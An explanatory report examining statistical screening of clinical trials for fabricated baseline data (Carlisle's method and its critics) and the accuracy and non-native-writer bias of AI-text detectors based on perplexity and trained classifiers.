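*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) applied the method to 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anesthesia journals, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If the reference model were right, 10 percent of trials would have a combined p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The actual share was 15.2 percent among the 5,015 trials that had not been retracted and 43 percent among the 72 that had.

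If retraction stands in for fraud, the likelihood ratio for landing in this extreme tenth is 43 divided by 15.2, or about 2.8. Carlisle also used a stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, which flagged 8 of the 72 retracted trials (a sensitivity of only 11 percent) and 82 of the others (1.6 percent), for a ratio of about 7. Even this may overstate how well the method works, since seven of the eight were Fujii's, and Carlisle's own analysis had helped to expose Fujii. Retraction is also a rough stand-in for fraud, because journals retract trials for lacking ethical approval too, and some of the unretracted trials may be undiscovered fakes. Piraino, in *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors*, also judged the method against retractions and found serious problems with both its precision and its sensitivity as a screen.

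Journals have since retracted at least 10 of the 90 flagged papers and corrected six, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. The fullest account came from the New England Journal of Medicine, where Carlisle had flagged 11 trials. Its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, told CBS News that the journal had settled 10 of them within a week by contacting the researchers. Carlisle was wrong about five, and in another five the researchers had used the wrong statistical term, so the journal printed corrections. The last, a large Spanish diet trial called PREDIMED, had real faults in its randomization. Six of the 11 papers therefore needed correcting. The journal found no fraud in any of them, though a week of correspondence with the researchers could have missed it.

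### Correlated variables

Stouffer's formula assumes that the p-values in a table are independent, but heavier patients tend to be taller and have higher blood pressure. If one group gets a few more heavy patients by chance, several rows of the table shift together, and the formula counts that one imbalance several times.

Brown found that one of the flagged New England Journal trials, a study of lamivudine for children with hepatitis B, listed two liver scores and their total. The combined p-value was 0.00002, and dropping the total raised it to 0.001. The two remaining scores were probably related as well. Carlisle had noted in his spreadsheet that the scores were correlated, but the calculation did not account for this.

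Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, shows how quickly the error grows. If every pair of z-scores has correlation ρ, Z is too large by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose ρ is 0.1, a modest figure. Variables with a correlation of 0.4 would produce roughly this value, because the p-values don't depend on which group has the higher value, which makes the scores less correlated than the variables. The table below uses ρ = 0.1 for honest trials with 3, 7 and 13 baseline variables and treats the scores as jointly normal.

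| Baseline variables | Correction factor | Honest trials in the extreme tenth | Honest trials within 0.0001 of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, independent | 1.00 | 10% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 3, correlated | 1.10 | 13% | 7 in 10,000 |
| 7, correlated | 1.26 | 19% | 33 in 10,000 |
| 13, correlated | 1.48 | 27% | 120 in 10,000 |

Carlisle's trials had just under six variables each on average. With that many variables, a correlation of about 0.3 between them would put 15 percent of honest trials in the extreme tenth, the share he found. But correlation can't explain the 43 unretracted trials whose combined probability was below 1 in 10¹⁵, because even the largest factor in the table would leave that probability below one in ten million. Some of the numbers printed in those trials must be wrong, through fraud or by mistake.

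Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, tested a related analysis that had helped to expose the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato. Mark Bolland and colleagues had pooled 513 baseline p-values from 33 trials by Sato's group and found 52 percent of them above 0.8, compared with an expected 20 percent. They put the probability of a departure this large at 5 × 10⁻⁸². Betensky and Chiou simulated properly randomized trials with the same sample sizes and 17 baseline variables each. A test that should have wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest sets of trials flagged 17 percent when the correlation between variables was 0.4, and 42 percent when it varied between 0.4 and 0.9. Sato admitted fraud, but Bolland and colleagues had assumed zero correlation when calculating the probability. Betensky and Chiou considered that assumption implausible,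 and the same calculation could implicate an honest group.

Bolland's team later ran their own simulations and concluded that correlation did not affect baseline p-values. The two results can be reconciled. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* explains that each p-value taken alone can be uniformly distributed even when the p-values in one trial are not independent. A histogram of p-values from very many trials can therefore look flat while the p-values within a single trial bunch together. This bunching matters for Carlisle's method, which judges single trials.

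### Rounded, skewed and yes-or-no data

Rounding can create false agreement between groups. Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients and reports a blood measurement whose true mean is 0.90 and whose standard deviation is 0.2. The group averages will typically differ from 0.90 by about 0.03. If the report prints one decimal place, both averages appear as 0.9 about 85 percent of the time, and a t-test on the printed figures gives a p-value of 1. In almost all the remaining trials, one group shows 0.9 and the other 0.8 or 1.0, which gives a p-value of 0.014. An honest trial of this kind will therefore almost never produce a p-value between 0.014 and 1.

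Skewed measurements cause a milder problem. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups of 10 patients. With normally distributed data, the p-values were close to uniform. With strongly skewed data, too many fell between 0.1 and 0.4, and only 3.7 percent fell below 0.05 instead of the expected 5 percent. Bland pointed out that age, the variable trials report most reliably, seldom follows a normal distribution. However, the effect should be smaller in larger groups, because averages over more patients are closer to normally distributed, and Bolland found little effect from non-normal data in simulations.

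Yes-or-no variables, such as sex or smoking, break the assumption that p-values spread evenly. With 10 patients in each group, Bland's chi-squared test had only 31 possible values, so its p-values could not spread evenly, and peaks and gaps remained even with 1,000 patients in each group. Carlisle's method was built for continuous variables, but others have adapted it to yes-or-no variables. According to *On the incorrect use of Carlisle’s method for dichotomous variables* (2022), the adaptation gives p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude. *Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud* reports an excess of false positives from the same mistake in simulated trials with 20 such variables, and offers a Bayesian test instead.

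### Trials that balance their groups on purpose

Few trials assign each patient by coin toss. Many randomize in blocks, for instance by shuffling two places on treatment A and two on treatment B for every four patients, which keeps the groups close in size. Under *stratified* randomization, researchers do this separately within each hospital or age band, which also balances characteristics related to hospital or age. Groups in an honest trial are then more alike than an ordinary t-test assumes, because the test is based on the differences that coin tosses would produce.

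Senn considered this a plausible reason why some trials looked too balanced. He also raised a subtler possible reason, which is that published trials aren't a random sample of the trials researchers ran, because journals prefer positive results and a chance imbalance at baseline can affect whether a trial gets one.

So far the data give the stratification argument little support. In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) found no significant difference between stratified trials and the rest. If anything, the groups were more often too alike in the unstratified trials.

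### Standard errors printed as standard deviations

The standard deviation describes how much patients differ from each other. The standard error describes how precisely a group's average is known, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. In a group of 43 patients, the standard error is smaller by a factor of 6.6. Medical papers often confuse the two. If a table labels standard errors as standard deviations, the patients seem nearly identical, and an ordinary difference between groups looks enormous. Labeling standard deviations as standard errors makes the groups look suspiciously similar.

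Brown found a standard deviation mislabelled as a standard error in a psoriasis trial. The table gave patients' ages with a "standard error" of about 13 years. Carlisle took the label at face value and converted the figure into a standard deviation of about 80 years, which is absurd for human ages. The trial's combined p-value was 0.006, but correcting the age label makes it unremarkable. In a third flagged trial, of epilepsy drugs, one group's average IQ was printed as 92.0. Replacing it with 103.0 reproduces the p-value of 0.07 that the researchers had reported, so a typing error seems likely. Brown chose these trials because they were high on the list and had few variables, so they may not be typical. They show that a single misprint can largely determine the combined p-value of a short table.

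### PREDIMED

PREDIMED tested whether a Mediterranean diet prevents heart attacks and strokes. It assigned 7,447 people at high cardiovascular risk to a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil, the same diet with nuts, or a control diet. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in 2013. After Carlisle flagged the trial, an audit found problems at several of its 11 sites.

Each site had a paper schedule that listed assignments in four columns by sex and age group. Yelland, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* that some sites worked down each column correctly, while others thought each row was for one patient and skipped the remaining entries. One site skipped the whole first page. Some researchers also gave members of a household the same diet without randomizing them individually, and at one point a clinic's patients all received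 the same assignment. People who share a home or a clinic tend to resemble each other, so assigning them together can leave the groups more different than individual randomization would.

The journal retracted the article on June 13, 2018 and published a corrected version at the same time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication*. In the new estimates, reported by DocWire News, the rate of cardiovascular events was 31 percent lower with olive oil (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 47 percent) and 28 percent lower with nuts (5 to 46 percent) than in the control group. Leaving out 1,588 people whose assignments were in doubt gave similar results. The corrected version reached the same conclusion but made a weaker claim about cause and effect, because the trial had not been fully randomized. Drazen told reporters, "There's no fraud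 here as far as we can tell" (W24, 2018).

Here the flag correctly indicated that patients had not been assigned as the article described, which nobody could have learned from the averages alone. The method has had other successes besides Fujii and PREDIMED. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* credits it with exposing papers from the surgeon Schietroma's group that had informed World Health Organization guidelines on giving oxygen around surgery. Journals retracted the papers, and the organization revised its guidelines.

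### Carlisle's reply and newer evidence

Carlisle answered Senn in the comments under the post. He wrote that when chance is a poor explanation for a misfit, researchers should by default suspect the model before the data. He agreed that many of the model's assumptions were false for some trials, but said it was an open question how much that distorted their p-values. Without individual patient records he could not correct for correlation or stratification, so he had published the results of a model he knew to be imperfect. He had deliberately left in obvious misprints to see whether the model would detect them. He described the paper as a test of a model that *might* detect fabrication, and noted that retracted trials fit it worse than the others. Senn replied that they disagreed about little, and asked why Carlisle needed to combine the scores, since leaving them separate would remove the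 correlation problem.

The journal Anaesthesia screens every submitted randomized trial. Its editors, Klein, Yentis and Clyburn (2018), wrote that they never reject an article on the screening alone. They ask for the original patient data, and many flags turn out to be the researchers' errors. This practice is the method's strongest defense, because a request for records harms an honest researcher far less than an accusation does. Asking for data does not help with published trials whose records are gone, or against a careful cheat. John Loadsman and Tim McCulloch, who wrote the editorial accompanying the 2017 survey, thought dishonest authors could easily learn to produce tables that pass.

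In the newest evaluation, from November 2026, Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials that PubMed had indexed in 18 days of February 2022, with no restriction on subject or journal. Of these, 26.2 percent fell in the extreme tenth, far more than in Carlisle's survey. The groups were too different in 18.3 percent of all trials and too alike in 7.9 percent. Klang and Olsson interpret the excess as a sign of problems with randomization and write that the method seems to withstand most of the criticism.

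Their own checks leave room for a milder reading:

- Mislabeled standard errors could account for 32 of the 149 extreme trials, which would lower the share to 20.6 percent.
- Assuming a correlation of 0.4 among all the variables in a trial lowers it to 17.1 percent, and 0.8 lowers it to 9.2 percent, though they doubt that correlations are that high across whole tables.
- Among trials with more than seven variables, 34.6 percent were extreme, against 18.9 percent of those with fewer. Klang and Olsson read this as an answer to critics who distrust short tables, but it is also the pattern that correlation produces in the worked example above.

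Software may also explain part of the excess of very different groups. When a difference is so large that the program rounds its p-value to the limit, Klang and Olsson keep the value, whereas Carlisle's analysis would have dropped it. Such a value gets a z-score of about 8.2, which in a trial with seven variables pushes the combined p-value past 0.999 even if the other six z-scores average zero. In Klang and Olsson's sample, 9.3 percent of trials had combined p-values above 0.999, compared with 2.0 percent in Carlisle's. Such differences are more likely to come from misprints than from fabrication because, as Brown pointed out, a cheat has little reason to invent groups that visibly don't match.

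Researchers also disagree about what a clean result proves. One team checked trials in spine journals, found no sign of systematic fraud, and told readers they could generally assume the trials were genuine. A response published in January 2025, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, objected that published tables can't show whether fraud occurred without an investigation.

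Some investigators have since replaced the reference model. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares the trials' p-values with those that Bolland's team collected from a large number of authentic trials, rather than with a uniform distribution. The collected p-values already include the effects of ordinary rounding and correlation. This is an improvement for judging a group's work as a whole, provided that the group's trials resemble the authentic ones in size, in the number of decimals they print and in the variables they report.

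## TOEFL essays and detectors that measure predictability

Random assignment lets a statistician calculate how much the groups in an honest trial should differ. No comparable rule describes how an honest student writes, so the first popular detectors of AI writing used language models, the same kind of software that writes the fake essays, as their reference. Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* (2023) reported that Edward Tian, a 22-year-old Princeton student, released one called GPTZero in January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT came out. It scored an essay by how easily a language model could have predicted its wording. Tian writes in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that half a million people used it in its first week.

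### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To score a finished text, a program looks up the probability that the model gives each token the writer actually used, given the ones before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, which is zero for a certain token and large for an unlikely one. The average surprise over all N tokens is the text's *entropy*,

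H = −(1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to N,

where dᵢ is the i-th token. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power H, so the two measures always rank texts in the same order.

Suppose a student has written "In my opinion, students should" and continues with "learn from their mistakes". With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the calculation for the last four words looks like this:

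| Word | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| learn | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| from | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| their | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| mistakes | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 1.39 |

The entropy, or average surprise, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the student had written "learn from their grandmothers" instead, and the model gave "grandmothers" a probability of 1/1024, that one word would raise the entropy to 2.77 and quadruple the perplexity to 16.

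The result depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Many detectors have used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, because companies often don't let outsiders see the probabilities from newer models. A low score then means only that GPT-2 assigns the wording a high probability.

GPTZero's second measure, *burstiness*, is the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence. Three sentences with perplexities of 18, 20 and 22 have the same average as three with 6, 14 and 40, but the second set varies far more. Low burstiness makes a text look more suspicious, on the assumption that human writing varies more in perplexity than machine writing does. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, extends this idea with a detector that uses the perplexity of the whole essay and the lowest, highest, median and average perplexities of its sentences.

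### Why predictable wording looks like a machine's

A program that writes by picking likely words should produce likely text. Turnitin's staff wrote in a blog post about their detector that AI writing had been reasonably easy to detect because it was "a little too probable".

The assumption holds well within a single kind of writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) had GPT-4o write counterparts to thousands of passages from Czech newspapers, magazines and books published between 2009 and 2019. They measured entropy with a small open model, Llama 3.2. The human passages averaged 3.30 and the generated ones 2.14, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.29.

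Assuming normal curves, which the scores roughly follow, a detector that flagged everything below 2.72, the midpoint, would catch about 98 percent of the generated passages and wrongly flag about 2 percent of the human ones. But human-written Czech Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40 in the same study, and abstracts of theses from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34. The same threshold would flag about 85 percent of each group. People who write encyclopedia entries and abstracts use stock phrases in a stock order, which makes their text easy for a language model to predict.

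### Seven detectors and 179 essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) showed that a threshold can misclassify a group of people's writing in the same way. The Stanford researchers ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, the Test of English as a Foreign Language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and the eighth-graders' essays came from a data set that the Hewlett Foundation had released for a competition in automated grading.

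On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.1 percent of the American ones. The best of the seven flagged 48 percent of the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, or 20 percent of the total. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most about 3 percent, or three essays. The 18 essays also had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, as one would expect if the detectors shared a reference model. A teacher who checks one detector's verdict with another may therefore get little independent evidence.

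Even a detector that caught every AI-written essay would have been nearly useless on the TOEFL essays. Because the false positive rate was 61.3 percent, a flag had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, meaning it could multiply the odds of AI use by no more than that. If one essay in ten was AI-written, a flag would raise the probability of AI use from 10 percent to 15 percent at best. For the American eighth-graders, a flag could raise it to 69 percent.

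### Changing the vocabulary

Liang and colleagues suspected that the cause was a limited vocabulary. A writer who knows fewer English words uses more common ones, which a language model predicts easily. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scimex's *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers* that fancier words make the detectors more likely to class a text as human.

To test this, the team asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share of essays flagged fell from 61 percent to 12 percent, and all seven detectors still flagged only one essay. The team then asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5 percent to 57 percent. As expected, perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones.

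The first of these experiments is the better evidence. ChatGPT had edited the TOEFL essays, so any trace of machine writing should have increased the number of flags, but the number fell. The second is ambiguous because the simplified American essays also contained words that ChatGPT had chosen. Some of the new flags may have been correct detections of AI editing rather than false alarms caused by simple vocabulary.

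The team also checked whether non-native writing is more predictable within a single genre. They measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after adjusting for reviewers' ratings (p = 0.033). This supports the explanation only weakly, because the p-values are not far below 0.05, a country is a rough guide to an author's first language, and the team did not report how many of these abstracts the detectors flagged.

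Changing the vocabulary also made it easy for cheats to avoid detection. The detectors caught all of 31 college admissions essays that ChatGPT had written, but only 13 percent after the team told ChatGPT to rewrite them in literary language. For made-up scientific abstracts, a similar instruction lowered the highest detection rate from 68 percent to 28 percent. A student who knew the trick would therefore have been less likely to be flagged than an honest student who wrote like the TOEFL group, so in a class with both kinds of student, a flag would have been evidence of honesty.

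### What the comparison leaves out

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and warned that the samples were small. Sample size is the lesser problem, because the gap between the two groups was 56 percentage points, while the margin of error for a single detector that flags 61 percent of 91 essays is about 10 points either way.

The larger problem is that the TOEFL essays came from one forum, so they are weak evidence about students from other countries, or even about Chinese students who don't post there. The two groups also differed in more than their first language, since one was preparing for a language exam, the other was in middle school, and they were answering different questions.

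Such differences can change a score by themselves. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had AI models write Russian texts on 45 tasks and changed only the instructions, from a neutral technical brief to a request to avoid the typical features of machine text. Although the same model wrote both texts in each pair, the scores from all four detection methods shifted. Three shifted in one direction, and the fourth, from a language model acting as judge, shifted in the other. The rigid form of an exam essay could similarly account for part of a gap that looks like an effect of the writer's language. Kirichenko did not test this on human exam essays, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

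*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats academic prose in a second language as a register of its own, with recurring features that make it predictable. On that view, genre conventions as well as a small vocabulary can lead a detector to flag a writer's work.

### Turnitin's reply on length

The seven detectors did not include Turnitin's, although more than 16,000 institutions used the company's software. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported that Taylor Hahn, a teacher at Johns Hopkins University, got an alert from Turnitin while grading a student's paper that spring. Teachers and students wanted to know whether the Stanford result also applied to Turnitin.

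Turnitin answered that the TOEFL essays were all shorter than 150 words, too short for its detector to judge. The company had already found a higher false positive rate on short texts when it tested the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. In 2023 it raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words. According to Higher Ed Dive, one of its executives acknowledged that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab".

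For its reply, Turnitin sampled essays by native and non-native writers from public collections, with up to 2,000 essays from each group above 300 words and up to 2,000 below. Above 300 words, both groups had false positive rates slightly over the company's target of 1 percent, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Below 300 words, the rates were significantly above the target and the gap between the groups was larger.

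Turnitin's defense is also a partial concession, because the company found the same kind of gap in its own detector and responded by setting a minimum length that excluded the texts where it appeared. The minimum is a sensible precaution, and a false positive rate near 1 percent is far below the 61 percent that had alarmed teachers. But the test was not sensitive enough to establish that no gap remained. With 2,000 essays in each group and a rate around 1 percent, a difference would be significant only if it reached about 0.6 percentage points, so non-native writers could have been flagged one and a half times as often without the test showing it.

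Most of the non-native samples were also short persuasive or informative pieces of the kind secondary-school students write. University papers are among the main things Turnitin's customers check, but the company said it had no comparable public collection of full-length university papers by native and non-native writers.

### Detectors trained for one exam

A stronger reply came from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs both the TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. In 2024 its researchers Yang Jiang, Jiangang Hao and colleagues published a study of GRE essays. According to the summary in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025), the team used 10,000 essays by real test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, written for 50 GRE questions. They trained classifiers on perplexity, computed with GPT-2, together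 with the linguistic features ETS uses to grade essays automatically. On essays not used in training, the best detector was right almost every time, and the team found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

So a detector can use perplexity without repeating the 2023 result. Part of the reason may be the other features, which in the ETS grading system include grammatical errors, word length and sentence variety. A non-native writer and ChatGPT may both choose common words, but they seldom make the same mistakes. The reference model probably matters more. The ETS detector was trained on writing by thousands of people who answered the same questions under the same conditions, many of them in a second language.

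Zu and colleagues tested detectors on essays from an English proficiency test, whose takers are presumably mostly non-native speakers. Test takers had ten minutes to write at least 100 words. Detectors that combined perplexity with linguistic features wrongly flagged between 14 and 41 of 1,000 human essays, depending on the training data, while those built by retraining a language model called RoBERTa flagged between 1 and 9. The essays were well below Turnitin's minimum length, so detectors do not necessarily produce the error rates reported in 2023 on short texts by non-native writers.

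Such accuracy requires training data that match the essays being checked. When Zu and colleagues trained the perplexity-based detector on essays by GPT-3.5 alone, it missed 522 of 1,000 essays by GPT-4. The number of false positives did not rise, since the human essays had not changed. Hao found a similar pattern with later models. Detectors trained on other OpenAI models did poorly on essays by GPT-5, but one trained on examples from every model in the study did well.

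Hao considers the 2023 study too small to justify banning detectors and compares a ban to outlawing cars because of accidents. But Hao also explains in the same chapter why the ETS result doesn't carry over to a classroom. An exam has fixed questions, set time limits, supervised writers and a large stock of authentic answers, none of which are available to a lecturer who pastes a term paper into a public website. Hao warns that detectors may have different error rates for second-language writers and that their accuracy drops sharply on short responses.

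### Czech essays, where errors raise the score

Al Ali and colleagues asked whether the original explanation holds in another language. They compared 450 Czech essays by non-native speakers, who had all studied the language for at least two years, with 450 essays of similar length by Czech schoolchildren. They left the first 50 tokens of each essay out of the entropy calculation so that the model had some context.

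The non-native essays were *less* predictable than the native ones, with an average entropy of 3.48 against 3.19, or a perplexity of about 32 against 24. When the researchers applied the same method to the English essays from the 2023 study, they reproduced the original result, with an entropy of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones.

They traced the reversal to spelling and grammar. A language model often splits a long word into several tokens. The first may be hard to predict, but the rest are usually easy. In a misspelled word, the later tokens are improbable too. Suppose the student in the earlier example writes "misteaks", and the model splits it into "mist", with a probability of 1/64, and "eaks", with a probability of 1/1024. The perplexity of the phrase rises from 4 to about 21, even though the student's vocabulary is no richer.

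A non-native writer's small vocabulary lowers entropy, while errors raise it. Al Ali and colleagues conclude that vocabulary has the stronger effect in the English essays and errors in the Czech ones, because Czech has more word endings to get wrong. In a smaller sample of 29 essays by proficient non-native speakers, most of them Slavic, entropy averaged 2.97, well below that of the less advanced learners. This was slightly, but not significantly, above the 2.85 of native writers aged 16 to 18.

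So an English learner who corrects every error, perhaps with a spelling checker, removes what made the text look human but keeps the small vocabulary that made it look generated. *Style as a Confound* directly examines the effect of editing, using academic manuscripts.

### Three kinds of detector on Czech text

The Czech team then tested whether detectors were biased, regardless of entropy. They trained two of the three detectors themselves. One was a naive Bayes classifier, which judges a text by how often each word occurs in it. The other was RobeCzech, a Czech language model that they retrained to separate human from generated text. The third was a commercial product, Plagramme. The table gives the percentage of human texts that each detector flagged.

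| Detector | Non-native essays | Native essays | Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Czech | 8.7 | 6.2 | 80.2 |
| RobeCzech, Czech | 32.6 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Plagramme, Czech | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Plagramme, English essays from 2023 | 23.1 | 0.0 | – |

None of the detectors consistently disadvantaged non-native writers of Czech, and the researchers concluded that there was no systematic bias. But they could check only 100 texts of each kind with Plagramme. Two flags in 100 texts are compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent, so they could have missed a moderate gap.

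RobeCzech at first seemed clearly biased, flagging 47.6 percent of the non-native essays and 28.4 percent of the native ones. The team then found that the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. When they replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 57.6 percent of the native essays. They retrained it on text with random characters and spacing mixed in, which produced the figures in the table. Kirichenko found a similar problem in Russian, where removing only the marks for emphasis changed a confident verdict from "machine" to "human".

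The thesis abstracts show that a good result on essays guarantees little about other kinds of text. The naive Bayes detector misclassified only 1 percent of the human texts in its validation set, which came from the same collection of newspapers, magazines and books as its training data. But it flagged 80.2 percent of 1,655 abstracts that students had published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 82.1 percent of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Academic Czech already had the features that the detector had learned to associate with AI.

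### Whether modern detectors still read predictability

Al Ali and colleagues also tested whether a text's entropy correlated with the detectors' scores. Among texts of the same origin, the correlation averaged no stronger than 0.2 in either direction. They took this to mean that detectors no longer depend much on perplexity. GPTZero's history supports this reading. According to its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company dropped both measures in the fall of 2023, when it moved to a trained neural network. In September 2025, however, the same page still described them as part of the detector.

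*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion. It compared trained detectors with Binoculars, which scores text by a ratio of language-model probabilities and uses no labeled examples. A simple classifier on top of an unmodified language model matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. The paper argues that trained detectors, like probability-based ones, largely measure how typical a text is.

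The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A text can be typical in ways that an average over its tokens does not capture, such as the order of its arguments or the shape of its sentences. A detector's scores could therefore correlate weakly with entropy and still penalize writers who stick to familiar patterns. A detector that no longer uses perplexity as an input may still reward unusual prose.

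Plagramme's result on the English essays fits this reading. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, yet its scores had almost no correlation with entropy. The improvement since 2023 is large, but a gap of 23 percentage points remains, and predictability as the Czech team measured it does not explain that gap. Some other trait of the TOEFL essays triggers a modern detector. The trait may be common in non-native English or peculiar to the essays on that one forum, and 91 essays from a single source are not enough to tell which.

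### What the 2023 finding still supports

Studies with other essays suggest a smaller gap in the same direction. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four openly available detectors on thousands of essays by American school students. The best detector, Desklib, recognized 85 percent of the essays by fluent English speakers as human, but only 77 percent of those by students still learning English. The other three also did worse on the learners' essays, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Two of these three recognized fewer than a quarter of the essays in either group as human, a much bigger failure than the gap between the groups.

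*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 detection systems on student essays. According to Pindrop, the company where the researchers work, most of the systems flagged English learners more often than native speakers. The effect was usually small and varied between systems, and no detector was fair or unfair on every measure.

People still cite the original numbers as if they described current products. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review in medical education, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7 percent for non-native speakers and 3.2 percent for native speakers across six experiments. It infers that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. That inference assumes that whichever detector a medical school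 now uses performs like the median of past experiments, and that every flag leads to an accusation. The 2023 detectors flagged an average of 61 percent of the TOEFL essays, but Plagramme flagged 23 percent of the same essays, and the ETS detectors flagged a few percent or less of short essays from an English exam.

Liang and colleagues showed that seven publicly available detectors looked nearly flawless on essays by one group of students but were wrong more often than not on essays by another. Their vocabulary experiment also identified a plausible cause. The Czech results limit that cause to certain languages and levels of skill, but they strengthen the broader finding that a detector can be accurate on one kind of writing and unreliable on another. One detector with a 1 percent error rate on published prose flagged four out of five human-written thesis abstracts.

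A school that wants to use a detector on non-native English speakers therefore needs to test it on essays such students wrote before 2023, and can't rely on the 61 percent figure instead. For university applicants, the closest thing to such a test is a check of a trained detector on old admissions essays by people who had also submitted TOEFL scores.

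## Academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT, scored by thirteen detectors

The TOEFL and American essays differed in topic as well as in their writers' first language. *Style as a Confound*, which Hyeonchu Park, Gahye Jeong and Bugeun Kim published in August 2026, avoids this problem by comparing each document with its professionally edited version. Wordvice, a South Korean editing company where Jeong works, supplied 135,389 such pairs from 2018 to 2025. Non-native speakers of English wrote the drafts, and native speakers edited them.

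The documents in 104,752 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers treat them as control data. Not all of them are manuscripts. Across the whole collection, 52.9 percent of orders were for academic editing and 37.6 percent for admissions documents, with business texts, TOEFL practice and translations making up most of the rest. Half of the documents have fewer than 950 words.

Wordvice's 25-page guidelines tell editors to correct grammar, clarity and word choice without changing the meaning. Editors may use software to catch mechanical errors but may not let AI rewrite anything. The changes were moderate, with added and deleted characters totaling 17.5 percent of the original length in the typical document.

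The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions of every document. Four use word probabilities directly, six adjust or combine them, and three are trained detectors.

### Word probabilities taken at face value

The *log-likelihood* detector's score is the entropy from the previous section with the sign reversed, so a high score means predictable text. The *log-rank* detector's score is based on each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens.

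*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) colors each word by how highly a language model ranked it among possible choices, with green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for all others. The researchers assumed that text generators mostly use high-ranked words, because choosing low-ranked ones produces incoherent prose. In their samples, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts. With the colors, 35 students told real from generated passages 72 percent of the time, up from 54 percent without them. GLTR was meant to help readers judge a text, but later studies reduced its counts to a single score and a cut-off.

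The last of the four detectors, called "entropy", measures how uncertain the model was before each word, regardless of which word the writer chose. This is the average surprise one would expect if the model itself picked the next word, which is not what this report means by entropy. This *expected surprise* is a poor detector on its own. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Fast-DetectGPT* that it ranked a machine text above a human one about half the time, the same as guessing. Researchers also disagree about whether high or low values are suspicious. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine texts edited by human experts, describes high values as the sign of a machine, while *Style as a Confound* flags low ones.

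### Correcting for how predictable the subject is

How predictable a text is depends on its subject as well as its writer. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the "capybara problem". If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain odd combinations of words, and a detector that never sees the request will score the text as surprising and therefore human. Formulaic prose such as the Czech thesis abstracts can cause the reverse error, because it is predictable even when a person wrote it.

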